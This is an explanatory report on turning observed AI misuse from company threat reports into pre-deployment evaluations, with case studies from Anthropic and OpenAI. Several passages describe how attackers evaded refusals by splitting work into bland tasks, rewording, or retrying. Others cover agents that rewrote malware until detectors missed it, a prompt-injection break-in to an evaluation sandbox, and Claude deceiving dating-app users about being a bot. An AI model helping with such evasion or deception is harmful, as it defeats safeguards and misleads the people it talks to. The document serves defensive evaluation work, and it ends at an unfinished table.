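# Using observed real-world misuse to design pre-deployment AI evaluations

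## Testing for misuse before release, and what real cases can add

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff and some outside testers try to find out what harm people could do with it. The results of these pre-deployment evaluations can affect whether the company releases the model, who gets it and under what restrictions. Companies also learn about harm from models that are already out, which spies, criminals and propagandists use. Investigators catch some of these users, and what they find is observed misuse, meaning the use of a model for a harmful purpose by real people outside a test. Observed misuse forms part of threat intelligence, the security industry's term for evidence about who is attacking, what they want and how they work. Companies publish threat reports describing selected cases that they found and stopped.

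People who write tests need to know what attackers do, and people who investigate attackers know at least some of it, so one would expect the investigators' findings to appear in the tests. Sometimes they visibly do, but public documents seldom state which incident led to which test. Readers usually have to infer the connection from dates and content, which is much weaker evidence than an explicit statement.

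### Capability and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a model is able to do. Testers often run it on a version that the developer has trained to rarely refuse, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop someone from getting harmful help. The two are easy to confuse because both can involve asking a model to do the same harmful task.

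Both kinds appear in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, a leading AI developer. A system card is a developer's published report of its test results for a new model. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

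Anthropic worked on one of its capability evaluations with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The test uses crashes that an earlier Claude model found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla has since fixed, sorted into 50 categories. The model has to turn a crash into an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. A working exploit, which must read a secret and copy it somewhere else, earns one point, and partial control earns half a point. With safeguards off and five attempts per category, Mythos 5.1 wrote 245 working exploits in 250 attempts, compared with 221 for its predecessor, Mythos 5, and 131 for Claude Opus 5. The test environment leaves out the browser's process sandbox and some other layers of defence, so the score measures only one important part of breaking into a computer.

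The safeguard evaluation looks quite different. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, and sent it more than 6,500 requests. Each task called for an exploit of a publicly documented flaw. The testers never got a complete working exploit out of Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions they did end up with one, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the decisive parts. There is no conflict between this result and the 245 exploits. The Firefox score describes the underlying model, and the Trajectory Labs result describes what a member of the public would meet. (The tasks differ, so nobody should subtract one number from the other and call the difference the effect of the safeguards.)

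Anthropic uses results like these to sort models into two tiers of cyber risk, and the tier helps determine which protections it must build before a broad release. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack methods but still depends on a human operator for large operations. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops new attack methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1, judged that it was approaching Tier 2, and added filters that block offensive uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the next release kept the same arrangement of one model in two forms.

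Human testers are expensive, so many safeguard evaluations replace them with a simulated user, a second AI model that plays the attacker in a test conversation by following a written description. At Anthropic, policy experts describe the attacker's persona, objectives and tactics, and a Claude model uses the description to write the attacker's side of the conversation. The experts' knowledge of real attackers can shape the test only through this description.

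### From threat model to test

Either kind of test needs an attacker to imitate. A threat model describes that attacker, their goal, their resources and the steps they would take. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) explain how to develop a test from a threat model, but they first define the decision that the test will inform. In their running example, a decision maker must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and worries that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The decision covers only the coming year and a single jurisdiction, which makes some tests unnecessary, such as a test about attacking nuclear plants in a jurisdiction that has none. The threat model then narrows the attackers to insiders, developers who work for the infrastructure operators. A risk scenario specifies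 further details, such as the class of target and the time frame.

The designers use the scenario to identify a critical capability, a skill that would make a real difference to the attacker's chances. It may be the attacker's bottleneck, the hardest part of the work, or something that lets the attack grow in scale. In the example, lateral movement qualifies, which means getting from one computer in a network to more important ones. Programming does not qualify because the insider can already program, and neither does researching the target from outside, because the insider works there.

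The last step is to set a threshold, the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. Malicious code that any basic security product would catch does little damage in a monitored network, so Gekker and colleagues suggest a threshold at which the system's code can move through the network and probably evade standard security products. They want experts to agree on the threshold while the test is being designed, rather than argue about it after the results are in.

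This is careful work, but the attacker's job, skills and sticking point are all reasonable guesses, because nobody in the example has caught such an insider. A tester with records of even two or three real insiders could check those guesses.

Computer security has an established way of keeping such records. An attack chain is the sequence of stages in an attack, from preparation to the final harm, and a technique is a specific method that an attacker uses at one stage. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, maintains a free catalogue of techniques called ATT&CK. MITRE (2026) describes the catalogue as based on real-world observations, which distinguishes it from a list of everything an attacker might conceivably do. The catalogue groups techniques by tactic, which is what the attacker is trying to achieve at that stage.

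The current version of the catalogue dates from 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' ordinary computer networks. Mobile phones and industrial control systems have separate lists. MITRE revises the catalogue as attackers change their methods. The October version added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, along with techniques in which attackers use AI. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, that month's version split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

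For a tester, the catalogue is mainly a shared vocabulary. An investigator can describe an incident as a series of entries, and a tester can check which ones the existing tests cover. An entry records that somebody used a technique, but not how often attackers use it or how much damage it does. Sundar (2026), in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, calls the wider practice of studying adversaries' methods and building defences from them "threat-informed defense". The work he describes at a MITRE centre now also covers insiders and fraudsters.

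### Plausibility, performance and observed use

In *The PPOu Framework* (2024), Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and Girish Sastry of OpenAI propose a way to assess how likely people are to use a given system X for a given malicious purpose Y. The assessment has three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. Real cases are considered in the third stage.

Plausibility concerns whether a system can do a harmful task at all, even once. Testers usually check this by red-teaming, which means acting as a hostile user and trying to make the system do the task. Success at a similar task can be enough to show plausibility, since a system that invents new harmless chemicals could plausibly invent harmful ones. Failure is weaker evidence that the system can't do it, because a better prompt, an extra tool or another attempt might have brought out the ability.

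Performance is how well X does Y, including how reliably and cheaply it does so and, above all, how much better it does than the alternatives. This last comparison is called uplift: how much more harm an attacker can do, or how much faster, with the model than with other available tools. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise drew policymakers' attention, but it did not compare the chatbot with a search engine, and later studies that examined uplift had less clear-cut results.

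Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express uplift as a ratio:

U = HAI / H

Here HAI is the performance of people working with the model, and H is that of people with only ordinary tools such as web search. A U of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a U of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If people cannot do the task at all without the model, H is zero and U has no finite value, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. They also ask for a third condition, the model working alone, to check whether the people contributed anything or only passed on its output.

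Studies like this take months, and Vaccaro and colleagues find that the existing ones, including those by large AI companies, often have too few participants or lack a control group. Testers sometimes instead ask participants to estimate how they would have done without the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results for its newest model, in which 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. These answers are useful, but they are opinions about H, what the participants could have done unaided, and such opinions are easy to get wrong.

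Observed use is about whether people actually use an AI system for a given harmful purpose, while plausibility and performance are about the system itself. The evidence for observed use comes from companies that monitor their own models, journalists and investigators who study public traces of that use, and incident databases.

Goldstein and Sastry think this stage is necessary because analysts misjudge what adversaries will do. One cause is mirroring, the assumption that adversaries will misuse a system in the way the analyst would. Another is that a model may have abilities that nobody knew about at release. They give the example of US government analysts in the 1980s, who feared that public source code for encryption would help the Soviets break into American networks. The Soviets did not do this, but criminals used encryption to hide their activities, including the exchange of child sexual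 abuse material.

One episode cannot establish Goldstein and Sastry's claim that such errors are routine, and they don't count the times analysts guessed right. But their argument requires only that testers are sometimes wrong about the attacker. More capability testing will not reveal that mistake, since a model can excel at a task that no attacker wants done. An experiment cannot settle the matter in advance either, because researchers cannot ethically give a new model to a Russian propaganda agency to see how the agency uses it.

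Goldstein and Sastry name three things an investigator should ask about in a real case: application, actor and frequency. Their example is of testers who fear that terrorists will use a language model to devise a chemical weapon.

- Application is the specific thing people do with the model. The terrorists might in practice ignore the chemistry and ask for help with timing, location and communication within the group.
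- Actor is who does it. The people asking about chemical weapons might turn out to work for a state with little expertise in chemistry. Investigators cannot always tell, and sometimes get as far as an internet address without learning who sat at the computer.
- Frequency is how often it happens. One terrorist who asks once poses a very different risk from dozens of groups that ask routinely and follow up.

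### From a real case to a test and back

A hypothetical fraud ring illustrates how observed misuse can lead to a test before release. A company's automated filter detects an account that keeps asking a model for polite letters from a bank. Analysts then investigate by linking the account to others and reading the conversations, and they work out that the letters are the first step in a scam. They share their findings with the colleagues who write tests, and perhaps with other companies, a government or the public. A test writer turns the findings into a scenario, which might be a task with a pass mark or a description for a simulated user. Evaluators run the test on the next model before it comes out, and the company uses the results to decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to use. After release, the public, including the fraudsters, can use the new model, and investigators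 begin to observe again.

The path from real misuse to a pre-deployment evaluation can break at several points. The developer of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, cannot see how people use it, so detection depends on traces elsewhere, such as criminal forums or leaked chat logs. There is also a lag between the first real use of a method and the first pre-deployment evaluation that covers it. The fraudsters may change their approach in the meantime, because adaptive attackers, human or automated, respond to defences.

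Some test writers work directly from large numbers of real conversations. A production-derived benchmark is a fixed test set modelled on difficult conversations that real users had with released models. Anthropic did something related for Fable 5.1. It sampled real requests, picked up by its monitoring, that asked for software flaws to be found. It then had a language model grade them and measured which ones its filters blocked. Anthropic itself says that this test draws on real use, though the source is a mass of traffic rather than any one incident. The Fable 5.1 system card also introduces sixteen new test scenarios for influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway an audience while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic describes these scenarios without naming an incident behind them, so any match with a known case would be an inference.

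Real cases can inform four choices in the design of a test. The most basic is which harms to test for. Goldstein and Sastry list past incidents as a source of ideas, along with expert opinion, lists of risks, policymakers' concerns and threat modelling. An incident can reveal a harm that nobody had thought to test for.

Real cases can also change which attacker an evaluation should assume. Suppose the decision maker in the infrastructure example learned that the real attackers were outsiders with a stolen password. The designers would then put researching the target from outside back on the list, after having removed it. The baseline for uplift would also rise, because a team of professional spies can do far more without a model than a bored employee can.

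Real cases also show which steps of an attack a test should include. People who imagine a propagandist will probably write a test in which someone asks for propaganda. Anthropic's new scenarios also contain requests that look like ordinary office work, such as debugging code, classifying posts and editing copy. A model may refuse to write the propaganda but help with all of these other tasks.

The hardest choice is how much weight to give each result. Frequency and severity both matter, but the most common misuse isn't always the most severe. Fraud is common, but evaluators should test what a model knows about pathogens without waiting for an AI-assisted pandemic. The frequencies also include only the cases investigators caught. Goldstein and Sastry warn that undetected cases may differ from detected ones, and that people who had no use for an older model may take up a newer one. Evaluators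 can therefore give a test lower priority when few cases have been observed, but a low count is a poor reason to drop it.

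## What published threat reports show

Much of what the public knows about attackers' use of AI comes from the companies that run the models, because they can read conversations that outsiders can't. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published threat reports since early 2024. Anthropic published three in 2025, and its newest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, came out in September 2026. It covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud, surveillance, weapons and biology.

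These cases are unrepresentative of ordinary misuse. Anthropic calls its own the most notable and novel it has found. A test designer can learn from them what a determined attacker does with a model, but not how many such attackers there are. The details to look for are who the attacker was, what they wanted, at which stages they used the model, what other software they connected to it, and what resulted.

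### State hackers

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002 (GTG, short for Generative Threat Group, is its term for people it has caught misusing AI). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, by three Anthropic staff (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), reports that the group ran Claude Code, the company's programming agent, on Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. The group connected the agent to open-source hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of letting a model operate other software.

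With this equipment, the model could run tools as well as suggest commands. It read the results and decided what to try next, from reconnaissance and the initial break-in through to moving between computers and stealing data. The group got into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

A second espionage case, GTG-20006, concerns a Russian-speaking operator whose methods match public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group tied to the Russian state. The main targets were Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, and companies that make parts for military drones. Anthropic found that the operator used AI at every stage, to draw up target lists, build and run the phishing system, carry out parts of the intrusions, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material.

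The agents also checked whether security products could detect the group's malware. When one did, they rewrote the malware and tested it again until it went undetected. The human operator intervened mostly to edit "skills", files of written instructions for the agents. A test in which a model writes one piece of malware, once, would miss this cycle of testing and rewriting.

Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the targets. The operator took mail from at least eight organisations, a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

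GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates. Anthropic describes their work as espionage but does not tie them to a named agency. Among other things, they continually searched for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. They connected a model to a decompiler, a tool that turns a finished program back into something like readable code. The model looked for likely flaws, wrote exploits and tried them on copies of the product in a lab. One workflow of this kind found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group also targeted about fifty organisations and stole student data from an education company.

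Anthropic assesses the uplift the model gave attackers in terms of speed, scale and depth, and judges that campaigns like these would have taken many skilled operators only a year earlier. That may well be right, but it is an investigator's estimate. In the ratio U = HAI / H from the previous section, a threat report provides some evidence about HAI, what people achieved with the model, but no measurement of H, because nobody observed the same attackers working without a model.

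### Scammers

GTG-15001, the fraud case in Anthropic's September report, is a network of more than 20 dating apps. A China-based studio ran the network and advertised it as fully human, but Claude ran about three quarters of the profiles, under instructions never to admit this and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Users paid to send more messages. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages.

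The remaining profiles belonged to gig workers. They persuaded doubtful users that the app was real by making live video calls and following users back on social media, which Claude could not do. A small model from another company suggested replies for the workers to tap, and an image model produced profile pictures. The studio's own software invented likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. No single AI company could have seen the whole scheme from its own traffic. The figures show the size of the operation but do not measure its victims' losses.

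OpenAI's scam cases look more traditional. Robbie (2026), in *ChatGPT accounts posing as law firms and attorneys banned by OpenAI*, describes a network that OpenAI named "False Witness" and very probably traced to Cambodia. The scammers targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. They posed as law firms, real attorneys and US authorities who could help recover the money, then charged bogus fees. They used ChatGPT for legal documents, messages and online profiles. In the romance scams described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), scammers used the model to write messages that might be more engaging and less obviously the work of a non-native speaker.

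In a later case, OpenAI banned a network that was probably operating in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city that public reporting has repeatedly linked to scam compounds and human trafficking. Criminal groups in the region lure workers with promises of ordinary jobs, then hold them through debt and coercion. OpenAI could not establish each person's circumstances, but whoever writes the description of a simulated scammer should consider that the scammer may be a coerced worker with a script and a quota.

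### Influence operations

Investigators commonly rate the reach of an influence operation on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. In Category One, the material stays within one community on one platform. In higher categories, it has spread across platforms and reached a wider public. Most operations that OpenAI tracks rate a 1 or a 2. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation that the company rated 5 and an Iranian one it rated 4. These were the first high-impact campaigns the company had reported, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (Johnson, 2026).

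The Russian group, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and meddle in politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. It ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented director named Mia Clark. It also spread fake audio, including a clip during protests in Bolivia in May in which a water company employee warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial. Johnson explains that such denials and fact-checks led to the high rating.

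The model played a smaller part in the operation than the Category 5 rating might suggest, because the rating describes the reach of the whole operation and does not measure uplift. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the think tank published was original research by Latin American employees, who apparently had no idea that they worked for Russians.

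The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Writing was a larger part of the model's role in this operation. The articles often drew few comments or reactions, so getting an article published is clearly different from persuading readers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers an earlier case that also involved a front organisation. The accounts promoted the "International Burke Institute", a self-described community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, OpenAI's models had not generated the site's content.

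Anthropic describes nine influence operations in its September report and rates eight of them. It places one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. Two of the operations are especially useful to a test designer because they differ so much.

Anthropic traced GTG-54002, a commercial operation, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France that ran about 70 fake local news sites in some 20 languages. The agency's software sent Claude real news stories and instructed it to return finished web pages in a fixed format, often with the same story slanted in opposite directions for different audiences. The operation published at least 8,913 articles, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on and spread them. Very few real people paid attention, and the operation rated a 2.

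GTG-04001 was a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who worked through a radio station that was already on the air. He used Claude to write scripts and posts, to draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to score staff articles to decide whom to fire. This operation rated a 4. The model helped both operations produce content, so the difference in reach seems to have come mainly from the radio station.

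Ordinary office work also appears in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). One group, probably a team at a private Chinese company with provincial government clients, posed as Americans who blamed data centres for high electricity bills. It asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips, but also for code to automate logins, help formatting spreadsheets, and edits to its work reports. The campaign appears to have won little genuine engagement.

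### When the harm is not in the request

Several cases include what happened when the model refused, which is valuable for designing safeguard evaluations. An Iranian developer building spyware to use against people inside Iran made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards did less well after he split the work into smaller jobs that looked like normal web development. A company in Istanbul that sold election manipulation in Malaysia responded to refusals by negotiating milder wording. In China, a user linked to a police academy tried again after a refusal and got guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control".

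In other cases, the requests contained little to refuse. The instructions for the dating personas read like those of any companion app, and no single conversation revealed the scheme to make money by deception. A Russian buyer who was evading export controls asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Anthropic notes that each of these requests looked mundane by itself.

The problem is hardest in the five biology cases. One researcher, who planned experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals, found the stronger models blocked and used Anthropic's weakest ones instead. Anthropic judges that these gave limited, mostly clerical help. Two other researchers, who worked on venoms and toxins, met almost no resistance. Anthropic had designed its filter to stop novices from making known weapons, but these two were doing expert work that could lead to painkillers or poisons. The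 company concludes that a filter can't reliably identify intent in such fields, and that access to the most capable biology tools should depend on who the user is.

Evaluators would therefore learn little about most of these people from a test made up of single, openly harmful requests. A better test would need long conversations, work split across sessions, and requests that are harmful only because of who is asking.

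### What 832 banned accounts did

Case studies don't show proportions. The best public source for those is the dataset that Guru and colleagues compiled from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned other accounts too, but the dataset includes only those that left enough detail to analyse. For each account, the team summarised the activity, extracted the methods and matched them to entries in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques, covering all 14 tactics in the version of the catalogue then in use.

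Most of the activity was preparation. Some 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools for an attack, nearly always malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Far fewer used it inside a victim's network. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement between computers. (These are counts of accounts, and whether such counts should decide how much weight a test gets is a separate question.)

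The team also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It has three components: the threat profile of the actor, the model's contribution to the harm they asked for, and the actual or potential impact. The evidence comes from Anthropic's safety filters, its own threat intelligence and open sources. Security analysts traditionally multiply such factors:

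Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Impact

ARiES adds them instead:

Score = Actor's profile + Model's contribution + Impact

Adding the components rather than multiplying them matters when one of them is zero. Suppose somebody with clear malicious intent gets working malware out of the model, but investigators find no victim. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because the impact is zero. Addition still counts the first two components, so the account stands out. An amateur with no bad intentions who accidentally makes a self-spreading exploit would also stand out. The score ranks cases by how much they should worry a defender but does not predict whether an attack will succeed, a limitation that Guru and colleagues accept.

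Guru and colleagues' main finding is that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also point to changes in what the accounts were doing. Account discovery (listing the user accounts on a system, usually after a break-in) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12%.

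These changes fit a real shift towards live attacks, but better recognition of live intrusions by Anthropic's investigators would also raise both the scores and the share of post-break-in techniques. The direction of the trend is believable, especially alongside the individual cases, but the size of the jump is less reliable.

The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27). The actor's technical skill correlated about as weakly with the other parts of the score (0.28). The typical account used 16 techniques in each half of the year. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more.

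Lateral movement was a much better sign. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, since Guru and colleagues say it gives techniques of this kind the most weight. They think GTG-1002 stood out because the software around the model let it link one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for a human. The catalogue had no entries for that kind of behaviour at the time, and Anthropic began talks with MITRE about adding some.

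### From added tool to operator

A year before the latest reports, the companies were describing more modest misuse. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI in new* (2025), the main finding of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that October, was that attackers were adding AI to their existing tools rather than building new workflows around it. Russian-language groups, for example, wanted help refining parts of their malware. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) still stressed that attackers typically combine AI with websites, social media accounts and other traditional tools, and sometimes use several models for different parts of the job.

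GTG-1002 became public only a month after the October report. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had directly executed or orchestrated most of the hacking operations the company described. It found that spies, criminals and lone activists used AI this way, some of them with attack frameworks that anyone can download.

The clearest criminal example involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. In one theft, they used AI agents for nearly all the work and collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. These tokens let a program into an account without a password. In another intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

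People still made the decisions that mattered most to them, picking the targets, reviewing the results and working out how to make money. Anthropic also warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, because a human directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, as attackers have for years. But with agents, one person could now do work that used to need a team.

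GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group that had previously attacked hotel booking systems, turned to the AI industry. It broke into a vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, the isolated environment where the vendor tests AI systems, by planting malicious instructions there. The sandbox held keys to several companies' models. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of gaining access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It failed, but people who test unreleased models should assume that somebody wants access to those models.

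The contrast between October 2025 and September 2026 is easy to overstate. The two reports come from different companies with different products, and Anthropic picked its cases because they were unusual. In its broader dataset, which ends in March 2026, most accounts were still at the preparation stage. The shift is much clearer in hacking than in influence work. In October 2026, the highest-rated influence operation OpenAI had ever disrupted was using ChatGPT mostly for internal paperwork. The evidence supports a change at the top end of cyberattacks and some movement in the same direction below it, but it doesn't show that the old pattern has gone away.

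### How far outsiders can check the claims

This evidence relies heavily on companies' accounts of their own products. Press coverage provides little independent verification because reporters usually work from those same accounts. For instance, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes its figures to Anthropic throughout.

Some cases do have independent support. In July 2026 Microsoft's threat intelligence team published its own report on the takeover of hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, a method Anthropic had seen from the operator's side in the GTG-20006 case. The investigation of the radio station in Bangui began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that had already reported on the station and that independently confirmed who was involved. The Dark Clark case has public denials and fact-checks. Anthropic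 and OpenAI also list fake accounts, web addresses or sample posts that other investigators can look up.

Evidence of this kind can confirm that an operation existed and who was behind it, but not how much of the work the model did, which is what a test designer most wants to know. Claims about the model's share of the work depend on conversation logs that only the company holds.

Another weakness is that some of the numbers come from the attackers. The Istanbul company's dashboard showed millions of views for one Malaysian official, which Anthropic says it cannot verify. The Dark Clark operators wrote their reports for a superior, whom they presumably wanted to impress. OpenAI's high rating is more convincing because it also rests on reactions from governments and journalists.

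The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI depends on data centres, and its June report is about foreigners who covertly campaigned against data centres and, probably, against OpenAI itself. In a long section of its September report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese competitors of training their models on Claude's answers. These interests don't make the findings false. OpenAI says that the data centre campaign played on concerns the public already had and that it found no sign of the campaign spreading beyond the campaign's own accounts, which a company trying to discredit its critics would be unlikely to emphasize.

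### What the companies do with their findings

Both companies say they ban the accounts, share information with authorities or other companies where appropriate, and improve their defences. This report is concerned with whether those defences include the tests that a new model goes through before release.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* team page states that investigators turn their findings into improvements to classifiers (automated filters that flag or block harmful requests), policies and product safeguards. It does not list pre-deployment evaluations. Guru and colleagues report that, after their study, Anthropic updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk actors and widened its probes, another kind of automated detector, to cover the behaviour they had identified. Anthropic also began work on signals for attacks that agents carry out over many steps.

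The September report goes a little further. In the case of the user linked to a police academy, where Claude refused at first and then complied, Anthropic says it is using the findings to develop new safeguards and train its models. Training at least happens before release, but a company can train a model on the lessons of a case without building a test from it.

OpenAI's statements are broader. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) says that each operation OpenAI disrupts helps the company "refine our defenses". *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) promises that OpenAI's intelligence, investigations, security, safety and policy teams will work together to anticipate how malicious actors might use advanced models. That work could easily include testing, but the report does not mention it.

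Anthropic's chapter on conventional weapons comes closest to explicitly linking observed misuse to new evaluations. It describes six cases, including a cell in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, test-fired it, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic writes that its Frontier Red Team, which studies what its models could do if misused, developed new evaluations "in tandem with this report". One set tests whether a model can work out where people are from fragments of information. Another tests weapons engineering, such as designing a drone that can hit a moving target. Anthropic says its models are making steady progress on these tasks.

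"In tandem" means that the two pieces of work happened side by side, and probably that the teams talked to each other. Anthropic does not say that a particular case led to a particular test, or that the results affect whether it releases a model. One of the six cases involved freelancers in Russia who were building a swarm of attack drones with software to steer them onto their targets. The similarity between this case and the drone evaluation suggests a connection, but that is an inference from their content.

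## What threat reports leave out

A case of misuse appears in a threat report only if the provider can see it, a detector flags it, an investigator pursues it, and the provider chooses to publish it. Some kinds of misuse are more likely than others to pass each step, so published cases can look very different from misuse as a whole.

### From misuse to a published case

A provider sees what people send to its own models and what the models send back, but much less of what happens next. Anthropic can often watch an influence operation while the operators are still planning it, but once the operation goes live, the company can no longer see it and has to rely on outside sources. Some attackers also use stolen API keys, the codes that give a program access to a model and bill the owner for it, so their activity looks to the provider like the owner's. In 2026, a hacktivist attacking European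 political parties worked entirely on stolen keys for a month.

Detectors then have to pick the misuse out of ordinary traffic, which is easier when somebody asks for ransomware than when the request looks routine, such as help with a spreadsheet. Anthropic needed an outside tip to find the Russian operator in Bangui, so its own detectors were apparently not enough. Goldstein and Sastry pointed out in 2024 that no third party was verifying whether AI companies catch particular kinds of misuse.

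A flag only gives investigators a lead. They still have to read the conversations, connect the accounts and work out who is behind them, and they tend to find more where they are already looking. Anthropic came across the French agency with 70 fake news sites because it was already investigating influence operations in the region. An agency doing the same work in a region nobody was watching would have been more likely to go unnoticed.

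Anthropic is open about publishing notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. This is sensible for a document meant to warn people, since few readers need to see another routine phishing email. Commercial interests may also affect the choice. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which covers how to detect AI systems that escape human control, draws on interviews with investigators who work from public material. The interviews consistently supported treating AI companies as interested parties, whose safety disclosures need the same scrutiny as anyone else's account of themselves. That advice applies equally well to threat reports.

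### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model. 900 are crude and ask openly for what they want. The other 100 are skilled and hide who they are, split up the work and keep their requests bland. The company's detectors catch 450 of the crude misusers (50%) and 5 of the skilled ones (5%).

Skilled share of observed cases = 5 / (5 + 450) ≈ 1.1%

Skilled attackers are 10% of the population but only about 1% of the cases that investigators see.

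If a test writer builds 200 scenarios in proportion to the observed cases, about two will feature a skilled attacker, compared with 20 in a set that matched the population of misusers. Suppose the next model's safeguards stop every crude attacker but no skilled ones. The model will score 99% on this test but fail against one misuser in ten, and those misusers could probably do the most damage.

Collecting more cases of the same kind doesn't correct the estimate. If there were 100,000 misusers instead of 1,000, the company would catch 45,000 crude ones and 500 skilled ones, and the skilled share of those caught would still be 1.1%. The margin of error would shrink from about one percentage point to about a tenth of a point, so the company would be more confident in the wrong number. Citing work by Baram, Vićić and Gartzke on records of cyber incidents, Goldstein and Sastry point out that gathering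 more real data may not remove the bias if the cases that stay private differ from the public ones.

A company that knew its detection rates could correct for them by dividing 450 by 0.5 and 5 by 0.05 to recover the original 900 and 100. But it doesn't know the rate for skilled attackers, and the answer depends heavily on that rate. Its five cases imply 50 skilled attackers if it guesses 10%, and 500 if it guesses 1%.

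Estimating the rate takes a different kind of evidence. Staff could pose as skilled attackers and count how often the detectors catch them. The company could also compare its cases with those that outsiders found independently. If outsiders knew of 20 skilled operations on its models and the company had caught only one of them, 5% would be a reasonable guess. (It might still be too high, because outsiders also tend to find the attackers who make mistakes.)

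Trends are unreliable for a similar reason. If better detectors raise the catch rate for skilled attackers from 5% to 10%, investigators will see ten skilled cases instead of five and may conclude that skilled misuse has doubled. Companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, acknowledges this problem in its own index of AI incidents, which relies partly on Anthropic's figures for banned accounts.

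Selecting cases for publication has the opposite effect. Suppose the company publishes all five skilled cases and the five strangest crude ones. Half of the published cases are then skilled, a larger share than among all the cases the company found.

| | All misusers | Detected | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
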